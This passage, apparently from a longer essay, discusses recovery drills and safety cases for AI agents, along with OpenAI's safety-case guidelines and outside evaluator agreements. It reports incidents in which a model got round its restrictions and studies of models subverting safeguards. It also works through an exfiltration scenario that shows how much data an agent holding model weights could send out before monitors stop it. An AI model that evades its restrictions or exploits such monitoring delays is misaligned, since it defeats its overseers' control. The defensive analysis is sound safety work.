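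An attack team can test these restrictions, even though no one can test recovery from a leak. The team can ask for a refund of $2,001, try to change the limit, and search every file the agent can open. These tests show whether the restrictions hold, but not what would happen if one failed.

#### Restarting the agent

OpenAI's experience suggests that four hours is rarely enough to fix an agent after a serious incident. OpenAI says it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. Help Net Security reports that after the July attack, OpenAI assessed paused workloads one by one before letting them resume. In another case, OpenAI built new evaluations and gave users more control before restoring limited access to the long-running model that had got round its restrictions. The shop can meet its four-hour limit because staff can do the agent's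 work in the meantime. A business that can't operate without its agent would need a much longer limit.

#### Putting the parts together

Separate tests miss the handovers between steps, so the shop also needs some full drills that run from the first planted change to the first new order. If twelve independent drills all passed, they would show with 95% confidence only that recovery meets the limits at least 78% of the time. The words "at most" in the claim imply a higher rate, so the case should state the percentage beside them.

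The list of parts may also be incomplete. thezvi worries about this in safety cases that list risks, since a case can cover every listed risk and still omit the one that matters. One remedy is to ask someone outside the team to look for missing parts and defeaters before the managers read the case.

When a piece of evidence expires, the shop has to act on it. If the shop changes the agent's model, the results for detection and resumption expire, but the measured time to copy the database is still valid. The agent should then lose its write access until staff have repeated the two expired tests. If the shop only writes "expired" in a document, the agent will keep working based on tests that no longer apply.

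### The argument over drill evidence

Drills are useful in a safety case mainly because an outsider can check the results. For example, an outsider can check whether a restored database contains Monday's orders and time how long the recovery took. Claims about a model's intentions are harder to check. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research is assessing at OpenAI whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards, which requires access to training data, records of changes to the training and the models themselves.

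Drill evidence also depends less on trusting the model. In Fokou's preliminary tests, three language models refused every harmful request whether Shield was on or off, so those tests could not show whether Shield worked. Fokou then sent the harmful calls directly, which tests the safeguard as if the model were already misbehaving. A script that deletes a database can test recovery in the same way. Detection is a partial exception, because companies increasingly use models to monitor other models. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, includes models that review an agent's reasoning and use of tools.

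The AI safety researcher Greenblatt, whose view Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that writing safety cases makes developers reason worse and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is built by collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Drills are useful on either view, because a measured recovery time is informative even to someone who rejects the safety case that uses it.

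#### Harm that recovery cannot undo

A more serious objection is that recovery can't undo the worst harms. Nobody can recall a leaked secret or a stolen copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and restoring a factory robot's software doesn't heal a worker it has injured. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes "instantaneous or irremediable" among the criteria for the risks that OpenAI tracks most closely. Restore drills can add little to a safety case for those risks.

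Tests of detection and stopping are still relevant, but much depends on the agent's permissions. Suppose an agent with access to a model's weights can send 1.25 GB per second out of the network, and detection and the start of human review take 18 minutes, as they did at OpenAI in September. If the reviewer orders a stop at once and it takes effect 35 seconds later, the agent has had 1,115 seconds, enough to send about 1.4 TB. Only 44 GB of that leaves during the last 35 seconds, so a faster off switch would barely help. Limiting outgoing traffic to 1 MB per second would cut the total to about 1.1 GB. Even 1.1 GB could be too much if the agent sends passwords instead of weights.

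The objection therefore limits what drills can support, but they still have value because a restore can repair much of the damage that agents have done so far, such as deleted databases and wrongly edited files.

#### A good record can lead to more risk

Managers who see a year of successful drills may give the agent more to do. Suppose a shop's agent can change 100 orders a day, and recovery fails 5% of the time. If every order changed on the day of an incident needs repair, an average of five will remain unrepaired. The shop then improves its recovery so that it fails only 2% of the time, and lets the agent change 1,000 orders a day. The average is now 20, so the expected damage is four times as large even though recovery is more reliable.

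The shop has good reason to expand an agent's permissions as it proves reliable. It should write the current limits into the claim and treat the evidence as expired if those limits are raised. Before raising them, it should run the drills with the larger amount of damage the new limits would allow. A record of successful restores should never justify permissions whose effects can't be reversed, such as reading the payment company's key.

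#### Developers grade their own drills

The people who run a drill usually also build the system, choose the scenario and decide whether the system passes. Fokou designed Parallax, wrote its tests and improved its rules after early tests exposed gaps. The 98.9% success rate comes from the improved version, so it may overstate how well Shield would do against attacks that Fokou had not thought of. Fokou has published the test suite, so others can repeat the tests and add their own.

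For a restore drill, an independent witness could choose the backup and the starting time, keep the sealed list of planted damage, and record the times. The witness should also see the plan before the drill begins. Otherwise, a team whose restore fails could call that attempt practice and report only the next one.

OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors show how difficult the terms can be. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish findings based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally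 confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. thezvi welcomes the assessments but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

The first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four claims Apollo will assess is about recovery. Someone witnessing a restore drill would probably need less access than Apollo does, because most of the evidence is in the restored system rather than in confidential training data.

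Publishing failed drills would help too. If a company reports 12 successes, readers need to know whether it ran 12 drills or 30. Attackers could learn from the failures, but the company could avoid most of that risk by publishing the number, dates and results of its drills straight away, and the cause of each failure only after repairing it. An outside witness could hold the full details until then.

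Publishing results may also discourage difficult drills, since an easy drill is less likely to produce an embarrassing failure. The company should therefore publish each scenario's general type along with its result, and let the witness choose some of the scenarios.

### What developers' documents require

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on a frontier model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

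OpenAI uses "containment" to mean keeping a model inside its test environment, which is narrower than keeping harm within a limit. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out what the company asks for:

- Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, research infrastructure and network boundaries, using versions of the model saved during training.
- They should also attack every service that the model could reach, such as a store of saved web pages.
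- They should keep records of what agents did in storage that nobody can later alter.

The guidelines also call for monitoring that can pause a run automatically. They apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not cover the shop's agent or any other deployed system.

Several of the proposed procedures that 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* would suit a recovery case. A member of another team should look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team should answer. Any senior manager reviewing the case can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the evidence. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the developer should immediately start a prepared plan to pause every affected run. Like the shop's rule about write access, this gives expired evidence a practical consequence.

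The proposal includes recovery, which thezvi's outline lists as "rollback ability" beside pausing and technical controls. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can remove its effects. Restoring an earlier version of the model would leave the generated data in place, just as restoring the shop's old model left the false note in its agent's memory.

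None of these published accounts mentions a requirement to show that a rollback has worked in a test. For containment, by contrast, OpenAI wants developers to attack the sandbox repeatedly. A comparable test of recovery would be to mark a batch of a model's output, let it spread through a copy of the training system, and ask staff to find and remove every trace. The test would measure the share of marked data they missed and the time they took.

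OpenAI has since begun to use safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to outside customers. After the July incident, the company planned continuous attacks on its own research environments, and it now runs them. The post describes several layers of protection, some meant to limit the consequences when another fails, but its evidence is about whether models can escape and whether monitors detect it.

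In a later proposal, reported on 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared standards that would require companies to show they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level of capability. For the first such level, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor what the model does. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards.

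Other documents give recovery little prominence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and summarises their main elements as evaluations for severe risks, information security, deployment safeguards and accountability. Recovery tests could count as a deployment safeguard, but METR's summary doesn't mention them specifically. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a brief secondary account, describes a yearly review of the framework and a plan for investigating, containing and reporting incidents, but doesn't mention rehearsing the plan.
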